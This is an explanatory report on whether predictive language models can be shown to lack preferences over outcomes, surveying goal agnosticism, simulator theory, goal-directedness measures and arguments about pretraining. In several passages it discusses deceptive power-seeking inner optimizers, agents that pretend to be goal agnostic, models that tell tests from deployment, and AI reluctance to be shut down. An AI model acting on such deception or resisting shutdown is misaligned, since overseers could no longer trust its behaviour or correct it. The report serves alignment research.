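# Can a predictive model be verified to have no preferences over outcomes?

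## What is a predictive model, and why might it want nothing?

A predictive language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of it. A program that calls the network repeatedly can write stories, computer code or one side of a conversation. Many researchers hold that a network trained only to predict text wants nothing. It can produce the lines of a man scheming for a promotion or the moves of a chess player trying to win, but on this view the network itself has no preference about the promotion, the game or anything else that happens in the world. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) write in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that the thing that generates the characters has no "beliefs, preferences, or goals of its own".

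Whether they are right matters because people now rely on such systems for answers they cannot check. A predictor with no preferences over outcomes could still be wrong, but it would have no motive to mislead its users or hide its workings from inspectors. If it did have preferences, it could have both motives, and its good behaviour in a test would prove little, since behaving well might be a way to get what it wanted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment, which makes test results harder to interpret. Ross Nordby's idea of "goal agnosticism" (roughly, a system that by default has no such preferences) depends on the claim, and so does Scientist AI, a predictor that the nonprofit LawZero wants to build so that it has none.

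### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A typical vocabulary, as Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, explains, holds 50,000 to 200,000 of them. Given the tokens $w_1 \dots w_n$, the network computes

$$P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \dots w_n),$$

a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. Training needs no human marker, because the text supplies its own answers. The network makes a prediction at each position in a document, an algorithm compares the prediction with the token that actually stands there, and it then adjusts the network's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that the real token would have come out a little more probable.

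Log loss measures the network's error as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. Suppose the training text contains "The cat sat on the" ten times, followed by "mat" seven times and "sofa" three times. A network that gives "mat" 0.7 and "sofa" 0.3 has a loss of $-\ln 0.7 \approx 0.36$ when "mat" comes next and $-\ln 0.3 \approx 1.20$ when "sofa" does, an average of 0.61. A network that gives "mat" 0.9 and "sofa" 0.1 has a loss of 0.11 on "mat" but 2.30 on "sofa", an average of 0.76. Splitting the probability evenly gives an average of 0.69. Predicting the true frequencies gives the lowest average loss, whatever those frequencies are. Statisticians call a loss with this property a proper scoring rule.

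Achieving low loss on a large and varied body of text takes more than counting word pairs. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) describes a small language model trained only on written records of chess games, one character at a time, without being given a board or the rules. The larger of its two versions produced legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against the weakest setting of the chess engine Stockfish, which plays at around the level of a club player. The model was trained to continue game records, not to win, but most players in recorded games are trying to win.

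A separate program generates text from the network's predictions. It picks one token at random according to the predicted probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and feeds the longer text back into the network. This loop is called autoregressive sampling.

### From base model to assistant

A network at this stage is a base model. It treats an instruction as text to continue, so a request for a poem about trees may produce a poem, or the next four items of a homework sheet. Researchers can turn it into a crude assistant without changing its weights. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an early method that placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question, so that the most likely continuation was another helpful reply.

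Developers now also change the weights, in a stage called post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which still trains the network to predict text, in this case example conversations with good answers. Many developers add preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse.

In reinforcement learning (RL), by contrast, the network trains on text it has produced itself. In each step of the RL run in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), the network made 16 attempts at each of 256 tasks. These were tasks that a program can check, such as writing code or using a software tool. Each attempt was scored on what it achieved as a whole, not on whether each token matched a correct next token. The algorithm compared each score with the average of the other 15 attempts at the same task, then made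 above-average attempts more probable and below-average ones less probable.

The order of the training stages varies more than the usual account suggests. *Represented but misread* (2026), which compares models before and after post-training, lists OLMo 2, an open model that went through fine-tuning, preference optimisation and then RL, and Apertus 1.5, another open model, which had RL before preference optimisation. A third line, from OLMo 3, applies RL directly to the base model. The developers of these models have published checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at successive stages, so outsiders can investigate at which stage a behaviour first appears.

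The term "base model" has also become slightly ambiguous. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists two stages between pre-training and fine-tuning. Some developers use one of them, mid-training, to prepare a model for later work as an agent, so a base checkpoint from 2026 may have been trained on a lot of text about AI systems carrying out tasks. In this report, the term means any model trained so far only to predict text, and the claim that a predictor wants nothing applies primarily to such models. The chatbots that people use have all been through post-training, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent gains in ability to it.

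### Simulators and simulacra

The essay "Simulators" gave this subject most of its vocabulary. A researcher writing as janus published it in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, and its examples come from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. janus noticed that the categories people used for thinking about advanced AI predated such models, and that GPT fitted none of them well.

AI systems were usually classed as agents, meaning systems that act to bring about a goal. In systems that learn games by reinforcement learning, it is natural to treat the trained network as the agent, but GPT is distinct from the agents it simulates. One prompt makes it continue a smuggler's plans, and another would make it continue those of the customs officer pursuing the smuggler. It can put both into a single scene and drop both when the scene ends. janus generalised this into a "prediction orthogonality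 thesis": a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goals, at any level of competence up to the limit of the model's own power.

janus also found "oracle" a poor description of GPT. Earlier researchers on oracle AI hoped that a machine confined to answering questions could give people superhuman knowledge without acting on the world itself. Nick Bostrom and others replied that an oracle might turn out to be an agent whose goal was to answer well, which would give it a reason to acquire more computing power. janus objected instead that GPT is trained to produce probable text rather than true answers, so a good predictor will make a confident mistake wherever that is the probable text. The essay quotes a user who got a correct answer by telling the model to simulate a "supersmart" version of itself, which should not be necessary with an oracle.

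In the same vocabulary, a tool is a system, such as a route planner, built to do one job. GPT isn't a tool in this sense, even though people use it as one, because it wasn't trained for any particular job.

In place of these, janus proposed "simulator" for the model and "simulacrum" (plural "simulacra") for whatever appears in the text it generates. The distinction is modeled on the one between the laws of physics and the things they govern. Those laws govern everything a student does in an exam, but it is the student who knows the course and who passes or fails. The student is one of many arrangements of matter that the same laws govern. In this comparison, GPT corresponds to the laws and a character in its output to the student. Marks and colleagues gave the base model behind Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a story in which Linda asks David for a reference, not knowing that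 he wants the same job. The model continued the story with David writing a lukewarm reference. The story makes sense only if David has a motive, but that doesn't settle whether the network has any motives.

The word "simulator" describes what happens when one samples from the model repeatedly. The text so far is the state of a small world, and the network supplies the rule for what comes next. The word does not imply that the network internally re-enacts the person who wrote the text. Eliezer Yudkowsky has pointed out that this method would fail on some text. A web page may print a cryptographic hash (a scrambled code that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse) followed by the password that produced it. To predict the password, a network that reads from left to right would have to reverse the hash. Even a perfect imitation of the author's thinking would not help, because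 the author started with the password.

Shanahan and colleagues took up janus's terms and added that the simulator need not settle on one character. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, and finally asks what the object was. If the user then has the program generate that last reply again, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits every earlier answer. A person who had picked an object at the start could not do this. For janus the simulator is the network and the rule it has learned, while Shanahan and colleagues also count the sampling program and the user interface as part of it. This difference matters here because it changes which system is supposed to want nothing.

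### Four things that might have a preference

Suppose someone gives a base model the opening moves of a chess game and lets it continue. At least four things here might have preferences. The first is the training process, an algorithm that changed the weights whenever the change lowered the log loss and that stopped running long ago. The second is the network it produced, which turns a game record into probabilities. The third is the pair of characters, White and Black, who each play in the record like someone trying to win. The fourth is the deployed system, which includes the network, the sampling program, and whatever people have built around them, such as a website that plays White against paying customers.

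Other divisions are possible. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that a user is really talking to a virtual entity bound to one conversation thread, with "quasi-desires" of its own. *The Artificial Self* defends several coherent boundaries, including the instance, the model and the persona. These proposals divide the character and the running system more finely but don't change what counts as the network.

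The desire for White to win belongs to White, not to the model predicting the moves. The model has White sidestep a trap and give up a pawn for an attack, but on Black's turn the same network, with the same weights, supplies Black's best defence. *You've never talked to a language model* (2023) illustrates this by turning the board round in the middle of a game. This would confuse two human players, whereas two chess engines would carry on as before. A language model likewise predicts both sides of a conversation, even when the software lets it write only one.

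Confusing the character with the network can also lead to a wrong conclusion about the network's ability. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender et al., 2026) studied Maia-2, a network that predicts the moves human players would make at a given skill rating. The study selected positions in which the network's prediction changes from a blunder to the best move as the rating rises. In those positions, the same weights chose the best move 14.4% of the time when the players' rating was set below 1200, and 89.4% of the time when it was set between 1800 and 1999. Simple classifiers that read the network's internal activity could detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, about equally well at every rating. Retraining only the final layer raised the figure for the weakest players to 82.8%. So most of what the network needed to find the best move was present even when it predicted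 a novice's blunder.

A third mistake is to conclude that a network wants a low log loss because training lowered its log loss. The network may want this, but that needs a separate argument, because the training algorithm can use a criterion to choose the weights without the weights encoding that criterion as an aim.

The last confusion, and the one most likely to do harm, is to treat a finding about the network as a finding about the deployed system. Suppose the website has the network play out each position fifty times and then chooses the move after which White won most often. The website now steers its games towards a White victory, against any opponent and from any position, although the network hasn't changed. Even if somebody correctly established that the network has no preference about who wins, the website's customers would learn nothing from this about the system they were playing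 against.

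## What would it mean for a model to have no preferences over outcomes?

Of the four things in the chess example, the network is the one that supposedly wants nothing. Nobody can check this without first saying what it would be for a network to want something. Ross Nordby, who posts as porby, offered a definition in *FAQ: What the heck is goal agnosticism?* (2023). A system is "goal agnostic" in this sense if it meets two conditions:

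1. There is only a negligible probability that a random sample of its behaviour will be "a dangerously capable optimizing process with incorrigible preferences over external world states".
2. The system "cannot be described as having unconditional preferences about external world states". The best description of it is a coherent agent with a utility function that "includes positive terms only for the conditional mapping of input to output".

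A utility function gives every possibility a number, called its utility, and a coherent agent always picks the option with the highest expected utility. An incorrigible agent resists people's attempts to correct it or switch it off.

"External world states" are everything beyond the system's own output, such as who wins an election, how much money is in an account, or whether a particular server keeps running. Nordby's main example is an ideal predictor. In an earlier post, *One path to coherence*, Nordby gives it a utility function that covers only its own outputs, given its inputs. It can continue one story in which a man makes a fortune and another in which he loses it, and its utility function doesn't include the money. Nordby writes in *Implied utilities of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow* that producing the right output immediately satisfies such a system's "values". The system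 fully controls its output, so it has no reason to acquire anything or change the world first.

A preference is "unconditional" if it is present whatever the input. A base model continuing a chess record shows White's preference for winning only because the record is in the prompt. Given a recipe instead, it no longer shows that preference. An unconditional preference remains unconditional when a stronger one outweighs it. In the discussion under the FAQ, Nordby imagines someone who dislikes bread (−1), likes cheese (100) and loves garlic (1,000). This person chooses garlic bread (999) over cheese but still dislikes bread. By the same reasoning, a model that refuses to experiment on people even when prompted to do so has an unconditional preference. Such a model isn't goal agnostic, even if the preference is a good one.

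Nordby uses "negligible" strictly. A 0.1% chance is far too high, and the FAQ compares an acceptable chance to that of guessing a block of text from its cryptographic hash. Text about a dangerous agent doesn't count against a system, because the sample has to be the agent itself acting. The system can still simulate a person wondering what to have for lunch, but not a genius bent on destroying the world.

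The sampling is also blind, so the condition is weaker than it looks and puts no limit on how easily somebody could get a dangerous agent on purpose. Nordby accepts that a system could meet the definition and still be "extremely fragile and dangerous to use". People who use a model for work choose their prompts, often because those prompts bring out a competent character with an aim, so they can learn little about their own risk from a rate measured over blind samples.

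### The switch, the chess player and the human

Nordby's first test case is a deliberately bad system that puts two bots in one box with a switch. With the switch to the left, the box runs InertBot, which does nothing. With it to the right, the box runs DevilBot, which tries to produce whatever output leads to the worst possible outcomes. The two positions share no preference about the world, so the box meets the second condition. It fails the first because setting the switch at random runs DevilBot half the time. For a language model, the prompt takes the place of the switch, and Nordby imagines, as an illustration rather than an estimate, a switch with $10^{500}$ positions, only one of which runs DevilBot.

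An optimizer could pursue, with all its power, any goal that someone types into it. Its preferences would depend entirely on its input, so strictly speaking it would have no unconditional ones. Nordby says that such a machine is still not goal agnostic. The first condition rules it out, because in Nordby's view a strong enough optimizer is dangerous with roughly any goal.

Nordby next considers a predictor trained on a single chess player. If it predicts perfectly, its outputs match the player's, so any utility function that fits the player also fits the predictor. Nordby concedes that this function probably isn't always goal agnostic. As the training data expands to include a go player, then every other game at every level of skill, then all human writing, computer programs and the logs of physics experiments, fewer preferences are common to everything the model predicts. Nordby says that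 a predictor of one particular human in all conditions is not goal agnostic, because people have unconditional preferences about the world and a system that acts exactly as a person would has the same effects. A predictor of all humans might end up with whatever preferences all humans share. It would then fail the definition of goal agnosticism, but Nordby would find that acceptable.

So two networks with the same design and loss function can get opposite verdicts, depending on how varied their training text was. Knowing that a network only predicts is therefore not enough to conclude that it has no preferences. The verdict on the single human also fits poorly with the distinction between the network and its characters. If the network can only produce one character, Nordby's definition assigns that character's preferences to the network, because the definition depends on how one can describe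 the system, not on what goes on inside it.

Whether a system has preferences over outcomes also depends on what we count as part of the system. Nordby regards a bare thermostat as goal agnostic, "in an uninteresting way", but not a thermostat set to 72 degrees. A base model with a fixed prompt is like the set thermostat. If a company always starts its chatbot with the same page of instructions, the model and instructions together form a system with far fewer possible characters than the base model alone.

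### Any behaviour maximizes something

The definition relies on utility functions, and it is far too easy to find one. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature twitching on the ground. Write $h^*$ for everything the creature actually does, and define

$$U(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h = h^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

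The creature maximizes $U$ perfectly. The same construction works for a rock, a clock or a language model. The researcher Rohin Shah concluded that maximizing some utility function doesn't make a behaviour goal-directed, because any behaviour maximizes some utility function and not all behaviour is goal-directed. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* sets out this argument.

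Finding a utility function that GPT-3's outputs maximize therefore doesn't show that GPT-3 wanted anything. Nor can we show that a predictor has no preferences over outcomes by describing it with a utility function that covers only outputs given inputs. DevilBot can be described that way too, by awarding a point for each output it would in fact give to each input. *One path to coherence* uses this kind of redescription constructively. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no consistent ranking of the three, but it can count as coherent without changing its behaviour if its utility attaches to its choices in each situation instead of to A, B and C.

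Nordby raises this objection in the FAQ and replies that the test is whether the system can be described as having unconditional preferences over external world states. If nobody can describe it that way, it is at least weakly goal agnostic. Finding a conditional description that fits the system is no evidence that it lacks preferences about the world.

The reply gets the direction of the argument right, but as it stands it proves too much. A model's outputs are events in the world, such as text appearing on a screen or in a file. We can therefore define a function that gives 1 to the history of the world in which exactly those outputs appeared, and 0 to every other history. This function is an unconditional preference over external world states, and it describes the model perfectly. If every such function counts, then no system, including the rock, is goal agnostic.

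One has to restrict the functions, and a footnote to the FAQ suggests how. By "best described", Nordby means that the conditional utility function is one of the simplest ways to describe the system. This seems to give sensible answers in the clear cases. "Make everything as bad as possible" describes DevilBot much more briefly than a list of its outputs for every input, whereas "continue the text as it would probably go on" describes a broad predictor more briefly than any list of aims. But Nordby offers no way to measure simplicity, and the length of a description depends on the vocabulary used. The reply is therefore useful as a description of what to look for, but it doesn't yet provide a test.

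### Putting a number on goal-directedness

Another restriction is to name in advance the variables the utility function may refer to, such as the result of a game, and to exclude the system's own actions. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to define a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG is how much better we can predict a system's behaviour if we assume it is pursuing a given utility.

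For a single decision, let $s$ be what the system observes, $d$ the action it takes, $n$ the number of actions open to it and $\pi$ the probabilities with which it acts. Then

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right], \qquad \pi_\beta(d \mid s) \propto e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]}.$$

Here $\pi_\beta$ is an imaginary agent that pursues $U$ with reliability $\beta$. At $\beta = 0$ it acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows it chooses the best action more often. It is the most random ("maximum entropy") of all agents that achieve the same average utility, so using it assumes as little as possible beyond the goal. The formula uses the $\beta$ that best predicts the real system and subtracts the score of a random guess. The result is a reduction in log loss, the same quantity that pretraining reduces, though here the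 tester makes the predictions.

In the paper's example, a mouse stands between two squares. Cheese lies to the left or the right with equal probability, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The imaginary agent goes towards the cheese with probability $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta})$, which is 0.8 when $\beta = \ln 2$. Its average log score is $0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 \approx -0.50$. A random guess scores $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$. MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two actions, and one that moves at random scores 0. Because $\beta$ may be negative, a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, so reliably avoiding something is as good a sign of a goal as reliably seeking it.

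Suppose a network like Maia-2, which predicts human moves at a given rating, is given a position with two legal moves, one that wins and one that loses. It assigns the winning move a probability of 0.8 when the prompt names a strong player and 0.2 when it names a weak one. A tester who uses only strong-player prompts, and chooses the result of the game as the target variable, measures an MEG of 0.19, the same as for the mouse. With equal numbers of strong and weak players, the winning move comes up half the time, so no preference for winning or losing predicts the moves better than a coin toss, and MEG is 0. If the tester then lets the utility function depend on the rating as well as the result, "win if strong, lose if weak" predicts the moves, and MEG is 0.19 again, although the network's weights are the same in all three tests.

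The first two results match Nordby's verdicts that a predictor of one player appears to prefer winning and a predictor of many players does not. The third shows what "unconditional" means mathematically. Leaving the prompt out of the target variables tests for unconditional preferences, and including it also detects conditional ones. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an instruction-following agent's goal-directedness can be measured only if the instruction is included.

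They also describe what happens if the tester includes too much. Any system that acts deterministically gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, as in the example of the twitching creature, provided the class of utility functions is rich enough. For a system that reacts to its input, the utility must be able to depend on the input as well. They note that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it writes would therefore reveal very little. The tester has to pick something the text affects, such as what a reader does next.

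The score can be low even when the system is strongly directed at something, if the tester didn't think to measure it. The score is also always zero when the system's actions can't affect the target. A model whose outputs nobody reads scores zero for every political outcome, whatever its preferences. Easier goals lower the score too. In an experiment on a 4 by 10 grid, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal region, and a perfect player's score fell because more ways of moving would have reached the goal by accident.

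Limited ability also makes preferences harder to detect, since a system may fail to reach an outcome it is pursuing. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate ability from goal pursuit by measuring how far a model uses its capabilities towards a goal it has been given. This helps when the goal is known, but anyone searching for hidden preferences doesn't know the goal in advance.

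Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one of their examples, a mouse beside a black hole ends up inside whichever way it moves, so a mouse that collects black holes moves just like one that wanders at random. Another problem is how specifically to describe the goal. A mouse heading for cheese may want any cheese, that particular piece, or anything that relieves its hunger. Their argument rules out a single true score for a system's goal-directedness. It is compatible with a narrower claim, that a model's outputs over a stated set of prompts show no sign of a preference about a stated variable. Researchers can test that claim, but it is much weaker than the claim that the model wants nothing.

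### Behaviour, internals and counterfactuals

MEG uses a behavioural standard, under which a system has a preference to the extent that its outputs look aimed at an outcome. This standard derives from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that people are justified in crediting a system with goals when doing so helps predict what the system does. An internal standard is stricter, because the network must represent some outcome as good and use that representation to choose its output. Under a counterfactual standard, a system has a preference if its outputs would change if their consequences changed.

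The counterfactual standard comes from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022). A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water, but it would do nothing differently in a wider pipe, so it isn't an agent. They contrast it with a mouse on ice. The cheese is probably on the right, and the mouse usually slides in the direction it sets off. If the ice changes so that the mouse usually slides the opposite way, a mouse that wants the cheese and knows about the change will set off to the left.

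The standards give different results for a thermostat. It switches the heater on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough, so its behaviour looks aimed at a temperature. It arguably meets a very simple form of the internal standard too, because it compares the room's temperature with a stored target. But if the heater were replaced with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the machine on whenever the room was cold, making the room colder. By the counterfactual standard, then, it has no preference about the temperature. Its designers did have one, and would have wired it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The weights no longer change after training, so the finished network usually can't adapt, but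 the network together with its training process can.

That verdict fits a maze-running program better than a language model, which can read about a change in its prompt. But if we tell a base model that the player who loses all his pieces wins tonight's game, its output will show White giving pieces away. The output changes because the text now describes a different game, in which such a player would move differently, and it would change whether or not the network had a preference about the result. A counterfactual test of the network would have to change what its outputs bring about, and inform it of this, without changing which continuation is most probable. That is hard to do when the only way to inform the network is to give it more text.

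*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, moved through grids towards a goal square. A small classifier could reconstruct a rough map of the grid from the model's internal activity, with about 70% of the squares correct. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Someone who judged the model only by its moves on the real grid would therefore have underrated how consistently it was heading for the goal.

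In other grids, Arghal and colleagues included a key but no door. The agent picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were steps towards it. By the behavioural standard, this is a slight preference for keys. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the agent learned to associate keys with progress during training, since keys usually mean progress in games. If so, the network may only be continuing the text the way texts about keys usually continue, and we can't tell from its moves alone whether it is doing anything more.

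The internal evidence doesn't settle the matter either, because finding a map in a network doesn't show that the network uses it to choose its moves. When Arghal and colleagues altered the internal activity at single layers, in the positions where their classifiers had found the map, the agent's moves didn't change. The moves changed only when they altered every layer at once, and then only at the positions of the grid itself or just before the move. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that there is any fixed goal to find. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, and a classifier that saw only the weights couldn't tell which task each had learned. They admit that the classifier may be at fault. Raw weights are a poor place to look for goals, so this result is weak evidence that goals leave no readable trace in a network's activity.

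### Predicting well and wanting to predict well

The preference people most often attribute to a predictor is a preference for predicting well. A network can give accurate probabilities without this preference, but a network that had it would also do other things to make its predictions accurate. To tell the two apart, Nordby proposes looking for instrumental behaviour, specifically whether the system makes predictions now that improve its predictions later.

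Suppose a model is writing a story by feeding its own words back in, and at some point there is a true 1% chance that the character starts counting aloud. Over the next hundred tokens, ordinary prose would give the model a log loss of about 2 per token, or 200 in all, while counting would give almost none because each number is predictable from the last. If the model predicts counting with the accurate probability of 1%, its expected later loss is 198. If it raises that probability to 10%, the expected later loss drops to 180, and the distortion adds only about 0.07 to the average loss on the token where it happens. A model that only tries to predict each token accurately will therefore assign 1%, but one that tries to minimize its loss over everything it will ever predict has a strong reason to assign 10%, or even 90%, and so produce more counting. The second model has a preference over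 outcomes, since it favours some texts over others because of what they lead to, whatever the prompt. Whether training on text that other people wrote could instil such a habit is a separate question.

A commenter on the FAQ asked Nordby what observable difference there would be between a goal agnostic system and an agent that wants to look goal agnostic and therefore does whatever such a system would do. Nordby answered that if the agent behaves this way in all circumstances, it is goal agnostic, and how it manages this is an implementation detail. Nordby's standard is therefore behavioural, but it covers every input the system could ever receive. The pretence does no harm if the agent keeps it up permanently, but an agent that would drop it in a single circumstance fails the definition from the start, even if nobody ever tries that circumstance.

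## Does training on prediction rule out preferences?

Nobody can try every input a network might receive, so those who think base models are goal agnostic rely mainly on an argument about how pretraining works. Nordby defends its three premises in the FAQ. In pretraining, a network can't make its later predictions easier by distorting an earlier one, so training never rewards it for steering. The training text comes from so many different people and processes that they share no preference for the network to learn. Finally, the network gets a correction at every token, which should remove a stray preference long before the network can hide it.

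Together these premises are a good reason to expect that pretraining alone won't produce a network with preferences over outcomes. They don't rule out such preferences, because two networks can predict the training text equally well and still behave differently on other text.

### Why steering doesn't pay

Suppose the next token in a story is "yes" half the time and "no" half the time. Even an ideal predictor has a log loss of 5 bits on the routine passage that follows "yes" and 25 bits on the quarrel that follows "no". A network that gives each token a probability of 0.5 loses 1 bit on this token, since loss in bits uses base-2 logarithms, and an average of 15 bits on the text that follows, for a total of 16.

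Now suppose the network puts 0.9 on "yes", the token that leads to easier text. Its average loss on this token is

$$-\tfrac12 \log_2 0.9 - \tfrac12 \log_2 0.1 \approx 0.08 + 1.66 = 1.74 \text{ bits.}$$

The later loss is still 15 bits, because people wrote these stories long ago and half of them continue with "no" whatever the network predicts. The total loss rises to 16.74 bits, and the training algorithm moves the probability back towards 0.5.

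The result is different if the network writes the story itself and training rewards a low total loss over the whole story. With 0.9 on "yes", the quarrel comes up only one time in ten, and the average later loss falls to $0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 25 = 7$ bits. Even if training still adds 1.74 bits for the wrong odds on the first token, the total is 8.74 bits, compared with 16. Reward-based training can therefore teach a network to steer toward text that is easier to predict, a habit that pretraining would correct.

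The formulas show where the difference comes from. Pretraining lowers

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log P_\theta(w_t \mid w_1 \dots w_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and the tokens $w_t$ come from a document. Changing $\theta$ changes the probabilities but not the tokens. When the network produces the text, training instead raises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim P_\theta}[R(w)],$$

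the average score $R$ of texts sampled from the network, and $\theta$ now also determines which texts occur. Because the score covers the whole text, an early token can earn credit for what comes after it.

Training prevents steering because the text is fixed and each prediction gets its own grade at once, not because the task is prediction. Nordby's post *Instrumentality makes agents agenty* points out that reinforcement learning could train an ordinary predictor if the reward reproduced the same corrections. One could also train a network to predict a long run of tokens, let a critic grade the result, and credit the early tokens with the later grades. Training would then favor early tokens that lead to results the critic grades highly. LawZero's formal argument for Scientist AI starts from a related condition. Text that already exists meets it easily, but a forecast that people read may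 fail it by changing the thing it forecasts.

### Planning ahead

One objection is that errors on later tokens shape what the network learns to compute at earlier ones. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, the computation at each position can use internal results from earlier positions. When the training algorithm corrects an error at token 200, it also adjusts the computation at token 150 that contributed to the error. A network reading the first line of a couplet may therefore work out possible rhymes ten words before it needs one.

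Training can even make an early prediction worse if that improves a later one by more. For example, if working out the rhymes takes up capacity and raises the loss on the current word by 0.02 bits, but lowers the loss at the end of the next line by 0.5 bits, training will favour working them out. *Instrumentality makes agents agenty* acknowledges in a footnote that some such trade-offs are possible when the text is fixed.

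However, the network's internal work improves the later prediction, while the odds it gives for the current word have no effect, because the next position receives the poet's actual word regardless of those odds. So a network can plan far ahead without improving its later predictions by distorting its output. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) calls a predictor "myopic" if it makes each output the best prediction possible instead of using early outputs to make later ones easier. A network that plans its rhymes can be myopic in this sense, so such planning isn't evidence that the network is steering the text.

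### Two networks with the same loss

After training, people use the network to generate text, and its own tokens become part of its input, so it could steer what comes next. Imagine one network that gives "yes" and "no" equal odds in every story, and another that does the same with other people's stories but puts 0.9 on "yes" whenever it recognises the story as its own. The training text contains only other people's stories, so both networks lose 1 bit per answer and pretraining doesn't favour either one. This is the main gap in the argument, because it leaves open that the network itself, and not just the characters it writes, has preferences.

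Training on prediction doesn't rule out preferences, because low loss doesn't determine which algorithm a model has learned. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares AIs with people. It argues that at the level where an AI is a next-token predictor, a human is a predictor too, of the next piece of sensory data. Yet people want all sorts of things, so the fact that a system learned by predicting isn't enough to show that it wants nothing.

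*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system was optimized to do from what the system itself optimizes for, if anything. A bottle cap keeps water in because somebody searched for a shape that would, but the cap doesn't search for anything. Evolution selected people for spreading their genes, but people mostly pursue other goals, such as food and company, and some decide to have no children. So training a network on prediction shows neither that it has no preferences nor that it wants to predict well.

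*Conditioning Predictive Models* lists nine things a capable language model might be internally. They include a loose collection of rules of thumb, an agent that tries to minimize its own loss, an agent that tries to maximize its accuracy over the long run, a deceptive agent seeking power, and a plain predictive model of the world. The paper then rules out the candidates that would probably predict too poorly to reach human-level ability. Of those left, only the deceptive agent has a goal other than some kind of prediction. The reasoning is that an agent with another goal must either lose accuracy by pursuing it or predict accurately as a means of achieving it.

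That reasoning holds if training has removed nearly all avoidable loss, but real training stops well before that. A preference that is weak, or that affects only a few documents in a billion, might increase the loss so little that the algorithm never removes it, even without any deception by the model. The argument therefore needs the premises about breadth and constant correction to explain why training should produce a harmless network instead of another with nearly the same loss.

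### Chess and antichess

Nordby imagines a network trained on records of both ordinary chess and antichess, where players try to lose all their pieces. If a habit of giving pieces away carries over into its predictions for ordinary chess, it might assign a 10% probability to players giving up their queen in positions where they do so 1% of the time. Its average loss on those moves is then about 0.1 bits higher than necessary, so training weakens the habit there. The same habit lowers the loss on antichess records, so training strengthens it for that game, and the network ends up with a habit that depends on which game it is predicting.

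The FAQ extends this to all the training data. Each new kind of text adds cases where a preference that ignores the context would make a prediction worse. Nordby concludes that, on broad enough data, the chance of an unconditional preference developing gradually within that data is "effectively zero".

This argument is convincing for preferences that conflict with a good part of the data, but much less so for preferences that nearly all authors share. People with very different aims, such as chess and antichess players, still tend to want to stay alive, have some money and keep their options open. A network that gave all its characters these drives would therefore seldom have a higher loss.

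Nordby answers that broad data also includes programs and physics logs, and that goals every human endorses would be acceptable anyway. The first answer shows only that a wish to survive won't appear in a log file. A network can distinguish a log file from a person, and could still attribute that wish to every person and AI it writes about. In the second answer, Nordby assumes too quickly that everyone endorses the drives everyone has. People accept one another's reluctance to die, but few would endorse the same reluctance in an AI system that its operators need to switch off.

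Even so, shared drives mainly affect the characters. If 95 out of 100 people in a certain kind of story run from the fire, a network that gives running a probability of 0.95 is accurate. But if the network gave survival a higher probability than the text supports, accurate prediction wouldn't explain the excess.

### Breadth can also favour search

Hubinger and colleagues give a reason to think that varied data makes training more likely to produce an inner optimizer, which they consider a danger and call a mesa-optimizer. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well by some standard represented inside it. Training is itself an optimizer, and the network it produces may be one too.

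Their model compares two ways of coping with variety. Let $P$ be the total optimization that training can apply, in bits, where each bit halves the set of behaviours still in the running. There are $N$ different situations, each needing its own behaviour. The network does $x$ bits of searching for itself in whatever situation it meets, and training must spend $f(x)$ bits to build a network that can do this. Training spreads the remainder over all $N$ situations, so each situation gets

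$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

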